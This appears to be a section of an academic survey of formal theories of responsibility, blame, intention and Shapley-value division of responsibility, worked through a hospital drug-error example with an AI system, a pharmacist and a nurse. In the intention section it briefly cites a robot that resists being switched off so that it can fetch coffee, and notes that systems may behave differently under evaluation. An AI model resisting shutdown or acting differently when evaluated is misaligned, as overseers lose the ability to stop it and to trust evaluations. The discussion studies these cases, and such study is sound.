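Whether an analysis starts from causal or strategic responsibility affects who is a candidate for blame. The two already differed in the drug error, and Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) prove in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* that they also differ in a framework where doing nothing is never an actual cause. In that framework, a prison guard who loads the gun that another guard fires contributes causally to the death, while a doctor whose absence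 lets a patient die can only be strategically responsible.

### The power to prevent it

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, build a logic of blame on power alone. They follow the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided. Their games last one round, in which all agents act at once, and one combination of actions may have several possible outcomes. On a given play, a coalition is blameworthy for a statement φ if:

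- φ is true on that play, and
- the coalition had a joint action that would have made φ false, whatever the others did and whichever outcome followed.

Their example is a case from California in which a four-year-old found a gun and accidentally shot and killed a two-year-old cousin. Police arrested the girl's grandfather for possessing a gun as a convicted felon and for child endangerment. Nothing he did made the death certain, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away, so he is blameworthy for it under this definition.

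Naumov and Tao prove that a short list of axioms, with two standard rules of inference, yields exactly the formulas that are true on every play of every such game. The main axioms about blame are:

- Truth: a coalition is to blame only for things that are true.
- None to Blame: the empty coalition is never to blame.
- Monotonicity: if a coalition is to blame, so is every larger coalition that contains it.
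- Fairness: a coalition that is to blame for φ on one play is to blame for φ on every play where φ is true.
- Blame for Cause: if φ cannot be true without ψ, a coalition to blame for ψ is also to blame for φ whenever φ is true. For example, someone who could have prevented all harm could have prevented the patient's death.
- Joint Responsibility: suppose two coalitions with no members in common could each be to blame, on some play, for φ and for ψ respectively. If "φ or ψ" is true, they are jointly to blame for it, because they could have taken both preventive actions together.

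The Fairness axiom has an awkward consequence on the ward. If we treat each agent's whole strategy as one action, the AI system is to blame for any harm, and so are the pharmacist and the nurse as a pair. But the nurse alone is never to blame, even after ignoring a flag. Otherwise Fairness would also require us to blame the nurse when there was no flag and the nurse could do nothing. To blame the nurse for ignoring a flag, we have to start the game at the nurse's turn.

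### Knowing how to prevent it

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) adds a condition about knowledge. Suppose a self-driving truck with failed brakes is approaching a junction where it should give way to a car. The car's driver can avoid a crash by either slowing down or speeding up, but can't tell which will work because they don't know the truck's exact speed. They slow down, and the vehicles collide. Under the logic based on power alone, the driver is blameworthy because they had an action that would have prevented the crash.

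As with strategic responsibility, the revised definition requires the preventive action to work in every situation that looks the same to the coalition, so the driver is blameless. A self-driving car that had received the truck's speed by radio and slowed down anyway would be blameworthy. An agent can be blameworthy without knowing that the outcome occurred, since a murderer is to blame even if they never learn that the victim died.

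The Fairness axiom now applies only across plays that begin in situations the coalition could not distinguish. The Blame for Cause axiom now requires the coalition to know that φ implies ψ.

This logic pools the knowledge of a coalition's members, which can make its verdicts harsh. In the variant with two kinds of patient, the AI system alone is not to blame for proposing the harmful drug, but the AI system and the pharmacist are to blame as a pair, even if they could not communicate before the proposal.

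Naumov and Tao also do not require the blameworthy coalition to be the smallest one. To defend this, they cite a headline that blamed millennials for the decline of American cheese. The headline does not imply that every millennial dislikes the cheese. Similarly, blaming "the ward staff" as a group does not justify disciplining any particular nurse.

### Blame when the agent is unsure

In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its *expected* degree of responsibility. To calculate it, we list the situations the agent considered possible before acting, work out the action's degree of responsibility for the outcome in each, multiply that degree by the probability the agent gave the situation, and add up the results.

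Suppose a hurried pharmacist lets a proposal through without reading it. The pharmacist believes that 5% of proposals are unsafe and that the nurse would heed 80% of flags.

| Possible situation | Probability | Degree of responsibility for harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| The drug is unsafe and the nurse would heed a flag | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| The drug is unsafe and the nurse would ignore a flag | 0.01 | 1/2 | 0.005 |

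The degree of blame is 0.045. The last row has a degree of 1/2 because one other thing, the nurse's habit, would have to change before a flag could make a difference.

The degree of blame depends heavily on whose probabilities we use. Suppose the vendor had sent a notice, which the pharmacist never opened, warning that 40% of proposals were unsafe after an update. Using that figure, the degree of blame is 0.36. If the pharmacist had read the proposal and seen that the drug was unsafe, it would be 0.9. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor does not know about a drug's well-documented side effects. The doctor's degree of blame is zero given the beliefs they had, but high given the beliefs they should have had.

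We can also use what the agent believes after the event. Once the pharmacist learns that the drug was unsafe, the figure is 0.9 again, even if the notice never existed. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have used each of the three states of belief. For blame, the beliefs the pharmacist should have had seem the best choice. If we used actual beliefs, people could reduce their blame by not reading, and if we used later beliefs, we would blame them for what they could not have foreseen. Using the beliefs the pharmacist should have had still requires someone to decide what a pharmacist ought to read.

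### The cost of acting differently

An agent who knew how to prevent a harm may have had a good reason not to. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) imagine that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died, but few people would blame Bob.

They compare the action *a* that the agent took with each alternative *b*. The comparison starts with how much likelier *a* made the bad outcome:

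δ(*a*, *b*) = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *b*))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative was more costly:

blame(*a*, *b*) = δ(*a*, *b*) × (N − max(0, cost(*b*) − cost(*a*))) / N

The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value any alternative gives. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger N is, the less an action's cost counts as an excuse.

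If the pharmacist knows that a drug is unsafe, letting it through makes harm certain, while flagging it leaves a 20% chance that the nurse ignores the flag. If flagging has no cost, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.8. The expected-responsibility method gave 0.9 because it also counts half of the cases in which the nurse would have ignored a flag. Suppose flagging would have meant leaving another patient in cardiac arrest, and we set this cost at 8. Blameworthiness then falls to 0.16 with N = 10, but only to 0.48 with N = 20. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective. A hospital that used the formula would need to choose N before looking at any particular case.

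This kind of blameworthiness depends only on what the agent could expect beforehand. The hurried pharmacist who believes that 5% of proposals are unsafe has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.04 each time they let one through unread, whether or not a patient is harmed. This figure leaves out the effort of reading the proposal. In Naumov and Tao's logics, by contrast, nobody is to blame for a harm that did not occur. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite research by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was mostly by the agent's state of mind, but also consider the outcome when deciding on punishment. A hospital could similarly use the degree of blameworthiness to decide who needs retraining, and penalize staff only when harm has occurred.

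The formula works poorly for agents who are certain that they can make no difference. A pharmacist who is certain that the nurse ignores every flag has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for letting an unsafe drug through. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend a similar result for someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. They add that nobody can be certain of such things. But if the pharmacist believes that the nurse heeds one flag in a hundred, the degree is only 0.01.

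The problem gets worse in groups. If each member of a fishing fleet justifiably expects the others to overfish, each has little blame for the collapse of the fish stock, but the fleet, treated as a single agent, has a degree of blame close to 1.

### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention as a separate part of moral responsibility and do not require it for blame. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would be at least as good for the agent. In their example, Rufus stands between his cousin Louis and an inheritance, so Louis plants a bomb to kill him while he is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were, so he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

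This simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. If we hold one death fixed, the other still gives him a reason to act. The full definition therefore uses the smallest *set* of outcomes that, once fixed, would remove his reason to act.

What someone counts as intending also depends on which alternatives we compare their choice with. Suppose someone can save two people and ruin a new pair of shoes, save one person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing, and they choose to save one. If we compare this choice only with doing nothing, they intend to save that person. If we also compare it with saving two, they intend to protect the shoes as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer to include the comparison with the morally best option, so their definition of intention depends partly on a moral judgement.

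Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome also depends on which variables the model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits and kills one person and stops before it reaches five others. The agent counts as intending the collision but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but as intending the death if the model has a variable only for the death.

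### Three levels of responsibility

Logics of agency can combine these conditions in a single language. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, add operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation to the "sees to it that" operator. This gives three levels of responsibility, each with an active and a passive form:

| Level | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
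| Causal | The agent sees to it that φ | φ is true and the agent does not prevent it |
| Informational | The agent knowingly sees to it that φ | φ is true and the agent knows that they are not preventing it |
| Motivational | The agent intentionally sees to it that φ | φ is true and the agent intentionally refrains from preventing it |

Ramírez Abarca's later paper, *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, makes the levels stricter. Motivational responsibility now includes knowledge, and above the causal level, the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise now means that the agent could have *knowingly* prevented φ. Ramírez Abarca calls this "leniency on blameworthy agents".

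An agent's obligations determine whether it deserves blame or praise for what it is responsible for. An agent *objectively* ought to ensure φ if all the best available actions would ensure it, given the facts. An agent *subjectively* ought to ensure φ if the same is true given what the agent can tell. Praise and blame are strongest if the agent had both obligations, weaker if the obligation was only subjective, and weaker still if it was only objective.

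These obligations cover only what an agent has the power to ensure. A pharmacist facing an unsafe drug ought to flag it, but has no obligation to ensure that no harm occurs, because the nurse may ignore the flag. To assess the pharmacist in this logic, an investigator should therefore treat the missing flag, rather than the harm, as the outcome.

### Is praise the mirror image of blame?

In the 2022 logic, if someone ought to ensure φ, praise requires that they saw to it that φ. Blame requires only that φ is false and that they did not see to it that φ. Praise and blame each have four degrees, which rise with knowledge and intention.

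For example, a nurse heeds a correct flag but cannot tell whether the drug is unsafe. Heeding the flag prevents harm either way, so the nurse *knowingly* prevents it and earns the second-highest degree of praise, or the highest if the nurse also intended to protect the patient.

If the nurse ignores the flag and the patient comes to harm, the nurse gets much less blame. As far as the nurse knew, the drug could have been safe, so they did not *know* that they were failing to prevent harm. Unless they failed to prevent it on purpose, they get the lowest degree of blame. That seems too lenient for someone who gambled that a warning was wrong.

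The stricter logic makes the two cases symmetrical by reducing the praise. Informational praise now requires that the nurse could knowingly have caused harm. Ignoring the flag might have been harmless, so the nurse had no such option and earns only the lowest degree of praise for heeding it. It makes sense to excuse people who knew of no way to prevent a harm, but not knowing a sure way to cause harm is an odd reason to withhold praise from the nurse.

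The strength of the nurse's obligation also depends on what counts as a good result. If only avoiding harm matters, the nurse has both an objective and a subjective obligation to heed the flag. If treatment matters as well, ignoring a flag on a safe drug is better than heeding it, so neither option is best in every situation the nurse considers possible. The obligation to prevent harm is then only objective, which weakens both praise and blame.

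The nurse who ignores the flag gets a lenient verdict because "knowing" in these logics means being certain. Adding probabilities makes it possible to represent weaker beliefs. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, if the nurse believes that 70% of flagged drugs are unsafe, the degree of blameworthiness for ignoring a flag is 0.7, before any reduction for cost. Streit argues in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* that adding probabilities also removes an apparent conflict between two leading stit accounts of responsibility.

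They assess blame by comparing an action with every alternative, but praise by comparing it only with a default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects. Otherwise Bob would deserve praise for not shooting Tom. A high cost reduces blame for not acting and increases praise for acting, although agents earn no extra praise for effort they could have avoided by choosing an easier, equally effective action. Agents must also intend a good outcome to deserve praise for it, but they can deserve blame for harm they did not intend.

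A nurse who heeds a flag deserves no special praise if that is the default on the ward, because doing so does not improve on the default. If the nurses there usually give the drug anyway, heeding a flag lowers the probability of harm by 0.7 and deserves praise, particularly if the nurse had to stand up to an impatient surgeon. A nurse who heeds flags only to avoid filling in an override form deserves no praise. This account seems closer to how people use praise than either stit logic, but under it the same act can deserve praise on one ward and not on another.

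### What an AI system can know and intend

In these logics, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it cannot tell apart from the actual one. Software tells situations apart by its inputs, so the definition applies to an AI system without any claim about consciousness. But the definition treats all the information an agent has received as known. If a patient's allergy appears on page 300 of a record, an AI system that received the record "knows" about the allergy even if that page has no effect on its output. A more demanding test would be to remove the allergy from the record and check whether the output changes.

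Intention is harder to define. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says that defining it formally is an open problem and that a leading textbook on multiagent systems called the attempt "the road to hell".

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can test on behaviour. An agent intended an outcome of its action if it would have found a different action just as good, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. Suppose a robotic surgeon performs a risky operation on a patient who would certainly die without it. If the patient dies, the robot did not intend the death, because it would still rather operate than choose an option that guaranteed death. If the patient survives, the robot intended that, because it would have had no reason to operate if the patient were certain to survive anyway. Necessary steps towards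 a goal also count as intended. For example, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's and corrects a flaw that allowed agents to intend outcomes they did not believe they could influence. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They also show how to infer the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models from their behaviour. This behavioural test is equivalent to the one based on the agent's own beliefs only if the agent adapts optimally when its environment changes, and adapts only when it gains something by its own measure of success, which real systems will often fail to do. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive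 AI* (2026) calls the definition behavioural rather than mentalistic and applies it to system design, to identify which outcomes explain why designers built a system as they did.

Suppose the AI system on the ward is trained only to keep drug costs down and proposes an unsafe drug because it is cheap. If the safe drug were just as cheap, the system would be just as likely to propose it, so the system intends the low cost. If the safe drug were also certain to cause harm, it would still cost more and the system would still prefer the unsafe one, so the harm is unintended. Ward and colleagues likewise conclude that Bob does not intend to destroy Alice's car when he burns down his garage for the insurance money, even though he knows the fire will destroy it. They note that the law's broader notion of *indirect intent* covers side effects that are nearly certain. This notion is probably more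 useful for AI systems, because a system that is indifferent to harm can be as dangerous as one that aims at it.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how far a system functions like an intentional agent. Evaluators would score it from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The average score places the system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer oversight. A hypothetical system that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0. That puts it on the second-highest level, so a lawyer might have to approve the contracts' key clauses.

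Nobody has yet validated the scale, and Chiappetta and Mahari warn that systems might behave differently under evaluation. The average can also hide important differences. A system with no foresight and full marks on the other four dimensions scores 3.2, the same as one that is fairly strong on all five. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend different restrictions for different profiles, so the five separate scores are likely to be more useful than the level.

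Meeting any of these definitions does not show that an AI system deserves blame. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that, beyond causal participation, moral responsibility requires agency structured by reasons and commitments, and the capacity to attribute actions to oneself. A system can meet Ward and colleagues' definition without having either, as the coffee robot presumably does.

Chiappetta and Mahari can accept this objection, because they explicitly deny that their scale measures moral agency. They want to know when to limit a system's memory, planning or freedom to start tasks. Other authors use a system's goals as evidence about people. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a reward function or a fine-tuning dataset as a record of what developers and deployers wanted. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) traces responsibility through chains of human intent,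 as the law does when a child or a domesticated animal causes harm. It assigns more responsibility to people who had a more specific output in mind.

A system's goals may not reflect its makers' intentions. For example, the developers of a system that minimises drug costs may have assumed that another component would screen out unsafe drugs. Their reward function would then be better evidence of carelessness than of intent, and blame would depend on what they should have known.

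Even these limited definitions of knowledge and intention help people decide what to repair. If the AI system proposed a harmful drug because it lacked the patient's test results, the hospital should supply them. If it had the results and harm made no difference to its choice, more data will not help, and the developer has to change the objective.

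## Dividing responsibility among the members of a team

Several agents can be responsible for the same harm to different degrees. A court that orders a vendor and a hospital to pay damages has to decide how much each pays, and a manager may want to know which member of a team contributed most to a failure. Researchers mostly use two formulas, one that measures how close each agent came to being decisive for the outcome and one that divides a fixed total of responsibility among the agents.

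### How close an agent came to being decisive

The first formula, from *Responsibility and blame*, defines an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. Suppose all eleven members of a committee vote for the same candidate. A single vote would decide the result only if five of the others had voted for the opponent, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins six to five, each of the six people who voted for them is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

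The degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6 after the first vote and to 6 after the second. Each comes from a separate thought experiment about one agent, so they need not add up to a fixed total. Halpern warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1.

Only changes count towards k. Holding a fact at its actual value does not increase k, so the degree depends on which facts the model includes. If a model of Suzy and Billy's stones includes only the two throws and the bottle, each throw has a degree of 1/2. If the model also includes whose stone hit, Suzy's degree rises to 1 and Billy's falls to 0.

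On the ward, if the nurse ignores the pharmacist's flag on an unsafe drug, the AI system and the nurse each have a degree of responsibility of 1 and the pharmacist has 0. If the pharmacist raised no flag and the nurse would have ignored one, the AI system still has 1, but the pharmacist and the nurse have 1/2 each, because neither could have changed the outcome unless the other had also acted differently.

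Chockler reports that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. One weakness is that it considers only the shortest route by which an agent could become decisive, and ignores how many routes there are. Baier and colleagues describe a coin game in which player 3 can prevent the bad outcome together with either of the other two players, who cannot prevent it without player 3. Their translation of the degree still gives all three players 1/2.

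The measure can also assign responsibility to agents who had no real influence. Halpern imagines two voters who control blocks of eight and three votes, and who both support the winner. The first has a degree of responsibility of 1 because it could have changed the result alone. The second has a degree of 1/2 because its three votes would have mattered if the first had split its block four to four. But the second voter could not have changed the result while the first voted as it did.

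### Sharing out a fixed total

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, takes every coalition into account. Imagine that the agents join a coalition one at a time, in random order. An agent's share is the average amount by which its arrival raises the coalition's value. For a team of n agents,

share(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain agent i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second bracket is how much i adds by joining them.

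Baier and colleagues set v(S) to 1 if S contains a responsible coalition and to 0 if it does not. They do this separately for forward, strategic and causal responsibility. On the basic ward, the smallest coalitions that can guarantee safety are the AI system alone and the pharmacist with the nurse. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival makes safety certain |
|---|---|
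| AI, pharmacist, nurse | AI |
| AI, nurse, pharmacist | AI |
| Pharmacist, AI, nurse | AI |
| Nurse, AI, pharmacist | AI |
| Pharmacist, nurse, AI | Nurse |
| Nurse, pharmacist, AI | Pharmacist |

The AI system's arrival makes the difference in four orders out of six, so its share is 2/3. The pharmacist and the nurse get 1/6 each. (The number of orders grows very fast with the size of the team, which makes exact shares expensive to compute.)

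In any single order, the agents' contributions add up to the value of the whole team minus the value of the empty coalition, because each contribution is measured from the value reached by the agents before it. The averages over all orders add up to the same amount, so the Shapley value divides a fixed total, unlike the 1/(k + 1) degree. For example, each winning voter has a causal share of 1/6 after the six-to-five vote and 1/11 after the unanimous vote.

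The same method gives these shares for the rest of the drug-error example:

| Case | Kind of responsibility | AI | Pharmacist | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ward, before the event | Forward | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Basic, nurse ignored a flag | Strategic or causal | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Basic, no flag | Strategic | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Basic, no flag, nurse would have heeded one | Causal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
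| Basic, no flag, nurse would have ignored one | Causal | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Variant, before the event | Forward | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Variant, nurse ignored a flag | Strategic | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Variant, nurse ignored a flag | Causal | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Variant, no flag | Strategic | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Some of these shares fit ordinary judgement, such as the share of 0 for a pharmacist who raised a flag that the nurse ignored. But when the pharmacist sees an unsafe drug and lets it through on the basic ward, the pharmacist's strategic share is only 1/6, the same as that of the nurse, who had nothing to decide. If the investigator instead assumes that the nurse would have followed a protocol to heed flags, the pharmacist's share rises to 1/2 and the nurse's falls to 0.

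Equal Shapley shares can also arise for opposite reasons. After an ignored flag, the AI system and the nurse get 1/2 each because either could have prevented the harm alone. In the variant before the event, the pharmacist and the nurse get 1/2 each because preventing the harm takes both of them. The 1/(k + 1) degree distinguishes the cases if we translate it as Baier and colleagues do. It gives the AI system and the nurse 1 each in the first case, and the pharmacist and the nurse 1/2 each in the second. Anyone who reports Shapley shares should therefore also report the coalitions they are computed from.

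### Chance

Mu and Najib extend the method to outcomes that depend partly on chance. If neither vehicle brakes at the snowy junction, a crash is certain.

The value of a coalition is now the probability of the crash when its members do what they actually did and everyone else acts to make the crash as unlikely as possible.

- If both vehicles are in the coalition, neither brakes and the value is 1.
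- If only the first is in it, the second brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.6.
- If only the second is in it, the first brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.2.
- If the coalition is empty, both brake and the value is 0.12, the chance that both slide on.

The first vehicle's degree of responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. These add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the vehicles could have avoided. Neither vehicle is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which is due to the ice.

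The method can be described more naturally, without assuming that outsiders try to prevent a crash they in fact helped to cause. Equivalently, it measures how much each group could have reduced the risk by acting differently while the others behaved as they did. The first vehicle could have reduced it by 0.8, the second by 0.4 and the two together by 0.88. The Shapley value of these reductions is again 0.64 and 0.24. When chance plays no part, the method therefore gives the causal shares of Baier and colleagues.

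If outsiders kept to their actual strategies, all four values would be 1 and both vehicles would have a degree of 0, because there would be nothing to compare their conduct with. A court might prefer to compare the vehicles' conduct with ordinary care. If drivers in the snow brake nine times out of ten and outsiders follow that habit, the degrees are about 0.59 and 0.23, and the unassigned part rises to 0.18. Choosing a comparison therefore also sets how careful people have to be.

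The degrees also depend on ability. The first vehicle has the higher degree because its brakes are more likely to work. If the second vehicle could always stop, the degrees would be 0.4 and 0.6. Mu and Najib find it reasonable to expect more of an agent that could have avoided the collision, and they want agents to weigh such degrees when choosing their actions. As a side effect, someone who fits better brakes and fails to use them gets a larger share of the responsibility than someone who never bought them.

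### The axioms

Researchers usually defend the Shapley value by listing properties, or axioms, that a fair division should have.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the value of the whole team minus that of the empty coalition |
| Symmetry | Two agents that would add the same value to every coalition get the same share |
| Null player | An agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing |
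| Additivity | If we add the values of two games together, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two games |
| Strong monotonicity | If an agent adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, its share is at least as large |

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies the first four. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) instead relies on efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, which together are also satisfied only by the Shapley value. Additivity is awkward for games like those of Baier and colleagues, where every coalition has a value of 0 or 1, because adding two such games can give a coalition a value of 2. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) notes that for these games a related condition, the transfer axiom, can replace additivity. It requires an agent's shares in two games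 to add up to the same total as its shares in two combined games, one where a coalition succeeds if it succeeds in at least one of the original games, and one where it must succeed in both.

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly et al., 2026), a survey of such measures, shows that other formulas break at least one axiom. The simplest is leave-one-out, which compares the whole team with the team minus one agent. On the basic ward it gives everyone 0 before the event, because any two members can keep the patient safe without the third. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, instead of by the number of orders that produce it. It gives the AI system 3/4 and the others 1/4 each, for a total of 5/4.

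Mu and Najib state that responsibility is monotonic, meaning that an agent's degree of responsibility cannot fall when we widen an avoidable outcome to cover more plays. The ward provides a counterexample. After an ignored flag, the nurse and the AI system each have degree 1/2 for the harm. If we widen the outcome to "the AI system proposed an unsafe drug", which is true whenever there is harm, the nurse's degree falls to 0 because the nurse has no influence over proposals, and the AI system's degree rises to 1.

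Their proof wrongly assumes that shares rise whenever every coalition's value rises. A share depends on the differences between coalition values, which can shrink while the values grow. Strong monotonicity avoids this mistake by comparing what the agent adds to each coalition. The same example also disproves Mu and Najib's claim that the degrees for two incompatible, avoidable outcomes add up to the degree for "one or the other". On this play, the AI system's degree is 1/2 for harm and 0 for an unsafe proposal that does no harm, but 1 for an unsafe proposal, whether or not it does harm. Their results on efficiency, symmetry and null players are unaffected.

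### Moral claims in disguise

The axioms look like bookkeeping, but several of them take sides on moral questions.

Efficiency is the most contentious. Suppose the hospital adds a second nurse who could also have withheld the flagged drug but ignored the flag. The shares of the AI system and the first nurse each fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although the first nurse acted exactly as before. This makes sense for damages, since the patient's loss does not grow with the number of people who caused it. It makes much less sense for blame, because a person does not usually become less blameworthy when someone else does the same thing.

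Friedenberg and Halpern's treatment of the fishing fleet has the same difficulty. The individual formula makes each fisherman almost blameless. They also calculate blame for each group, based on how far it could have reduced the risk by coordinating and how hard that would have been. If the fishermen share no language, even the whole group has little blame. If coordination was easy, the group's blame is close to 1, and the Shapley value divides it among the members. In a fleet of a hundred identical members, each still gets only about 0.01. The shares now add up to the right total, but anyone who thought it wrong to call each fisherman nearly blameless will have much the same objection.

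Under symmetry, an agent's share of responsibility depends only on its power. After an ignored flag, the nurse and the AI system therefore have equal shares, whatever their duties, training or moral status. Porter and colleagues hold that software cannot bear moral responsibility, so they would have to pass the AI system's half to someone else, such as the vendor. Removing the AI system from the list of agents and treating its proposal as a fixed event would not do this, because the nurse would then be the only one who could have prevented the harm, and the nurse's share would rise from 1/2 to 1.

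The null-player axiom assigns no responsibility to people whose wrongdoing could have made no difference to the outcome, but the law punishes some failed attempts.

The shares also depend on who counts as one agent, which the axioms do not settle. Naudot and colleagues point out that grouping players changes the game, so scores under different groupings are not comparable. If we treat the pharmacist and the nurse as a single agent, "the staff", the AI system's forward share on the basic ward falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and the staff's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A vendor could also reduce its system's total to 1/2 by describing the system as two components that must both work for the proposal to be safe. Adding the developer, who could have prevented all harm by testing, gives 5/12 each to the developer and the AI system and 1/12 each to the pharmacist and the nurse. The Owen value, a two-stage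 version of the Shapley value, divides the total between groups first and then within them. With the staff as one group, it gives the AI system 1/2 and the pharmacist and the nurse 1/4 each. Someone still has to choose the groups, and it should not be a party to the dispute.

### Responsibility without a fixed total

Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, do not require efficiency. They study how responsible a group is for an outcome when its members are uncertain about the situation, chance events and each other. They score each decision from 0 to 1 by how much it raised the risk of harm, then combine the members' scores.

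They consider several ways to score a decision. *Risk taking* is the largest amount by which the decision raised the risk above the lowest level the agent could have achieved, across every situation the agent could not rule out and every way the others might act. *Negligence* is the decision's risk-taking score minus that of the agent's least risky option, so an agent with only risky options is not penalised for choosing the best of them.

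These scores handle the silent pharmacist better than the Shapley value does, because nobody's score falls when someone else also did wrong. On the basic ward, a pharmacist who lets an unsafe drug through scores 1 on both measures, since the nurse might have heeded a flag. The AI system also scores 1 for proposing the drug, and the nurse has no score because she made no decision.

To combine scores, Hiller and colleagues favour a formula they call the modified product: multiply together one minus each score, and subtract the result from 1. If a machine operator ignores a warning and the decision scores 0.9, ignoring it again with the same score brings the total to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. They prove that this is the only formula of its kind that meets four conditions:

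- The result is linear in each score.
- It does not matter who made a decision or when.
- A score of 0 changes nothing.
- A single score of 1 makes the total 1.

These conditions contain moral claims too. The last condition means that good conduct never makes up for a fully culpable decision. The second means that the last person who could have prevented a harm gets no extra weight for being last. Hiller and colleagues suggest that future work could give more weight to recent decisions.

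Their main negative result concerns two driverless vehicles that approach each other on a two-lane road. They pass safely if both move to their own right or both to their own left, and crash otherwise. The second vehicle has to choose without knowing what the first has chosen. Three requirements seem reasonable:

- A choice that certainly avoids the crash, when any other would cause it, scores 0.
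- A choice that certainly causes the crash, when any other would avoid it, scores 1.
- The same choice scores the same in situations that the agent cannot tell apart.

No scoring rule can meet all three. Moving right must score 0 for the second vehicle if the first has moved right, and 1 if the first has moved left. But the second vehicle cannot tell these situations apart, so the two scores must be equal.

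Risk taking gives each vehicle a score of 1 whichever way it moves, so neither can avoid responsibility. Negligence gives each a score of 0, so nobody is responsible for the crash. Similarly, the AI system in the variant with two kinds of patient scores 1 for risk taking and 0 for negligence, whichever drug it chooses. Hiller and colleagues prove that any rule that treats indistinguishable situations alike must sometimes either leave nobody responsible for an avoidable harm or leave some group with no way to avoid responsibility.

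### Responsibility voids

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that committees can produce responsibility voids, outcomes for which no individual is responsible. If a committee votes separately on several connected questions, the majority votes can combine into a decision that every member opposes. In an early draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) replied that such conclusions are drawn too quickly and arise mainly from the method of analysis. On their account, the members are responsible if they could reasonably have voted strategically instead of sincerely, and the void appears only if one assumes that they were not allowed to vote strategically.

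Other voids are harder to dismiss. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each goes to a different one of two equally likely places. Each friend's choice helped cause the failure to meet, but neither had an option less likely to lead to it, so neither is responsible under Braham and van Hees's conditions. A void can also arise when everyone has a false but justified belief that leads them to rule out the possibility that matters. Braham and van Hees consider such voids unlikely in committees, but are less reassured about other settings. They want institutions to prevent voids where the harm is serious, so that decision-makers have a reason to stop the harm from happening again.

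Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, prove a theorem about a large class of decision procedures. If a procedure never produces a void, and everyone who is responsible for any feature of an outcome is always responsible for exactly the same features, then one person can dictate the outcome. A team without a dictator must therefore accept either voids or *fragmentation*, in which different people are responsible for different features. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation. The ward already has some fragmentation, which a table of shares for the harm alone would not show. After an ignored flag, the AI system is responsible for both the unsafe proposal and the harm, while the nurse is responsible only for the harm.

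Dividing a total by formula seems to remove responsibility voids. In Baier and colleagues' account, every agent's share is 0 only if the outcome could never occur or the agents could not have prevented it even together. The two friends could have met if they had coordinated, so each gets a share of 1/2. This does not answer Braham and van Hees's point that neither friend had a better option, because the total depends on what the pair could have done, and efficiency requires dividing all of it between the individuals.

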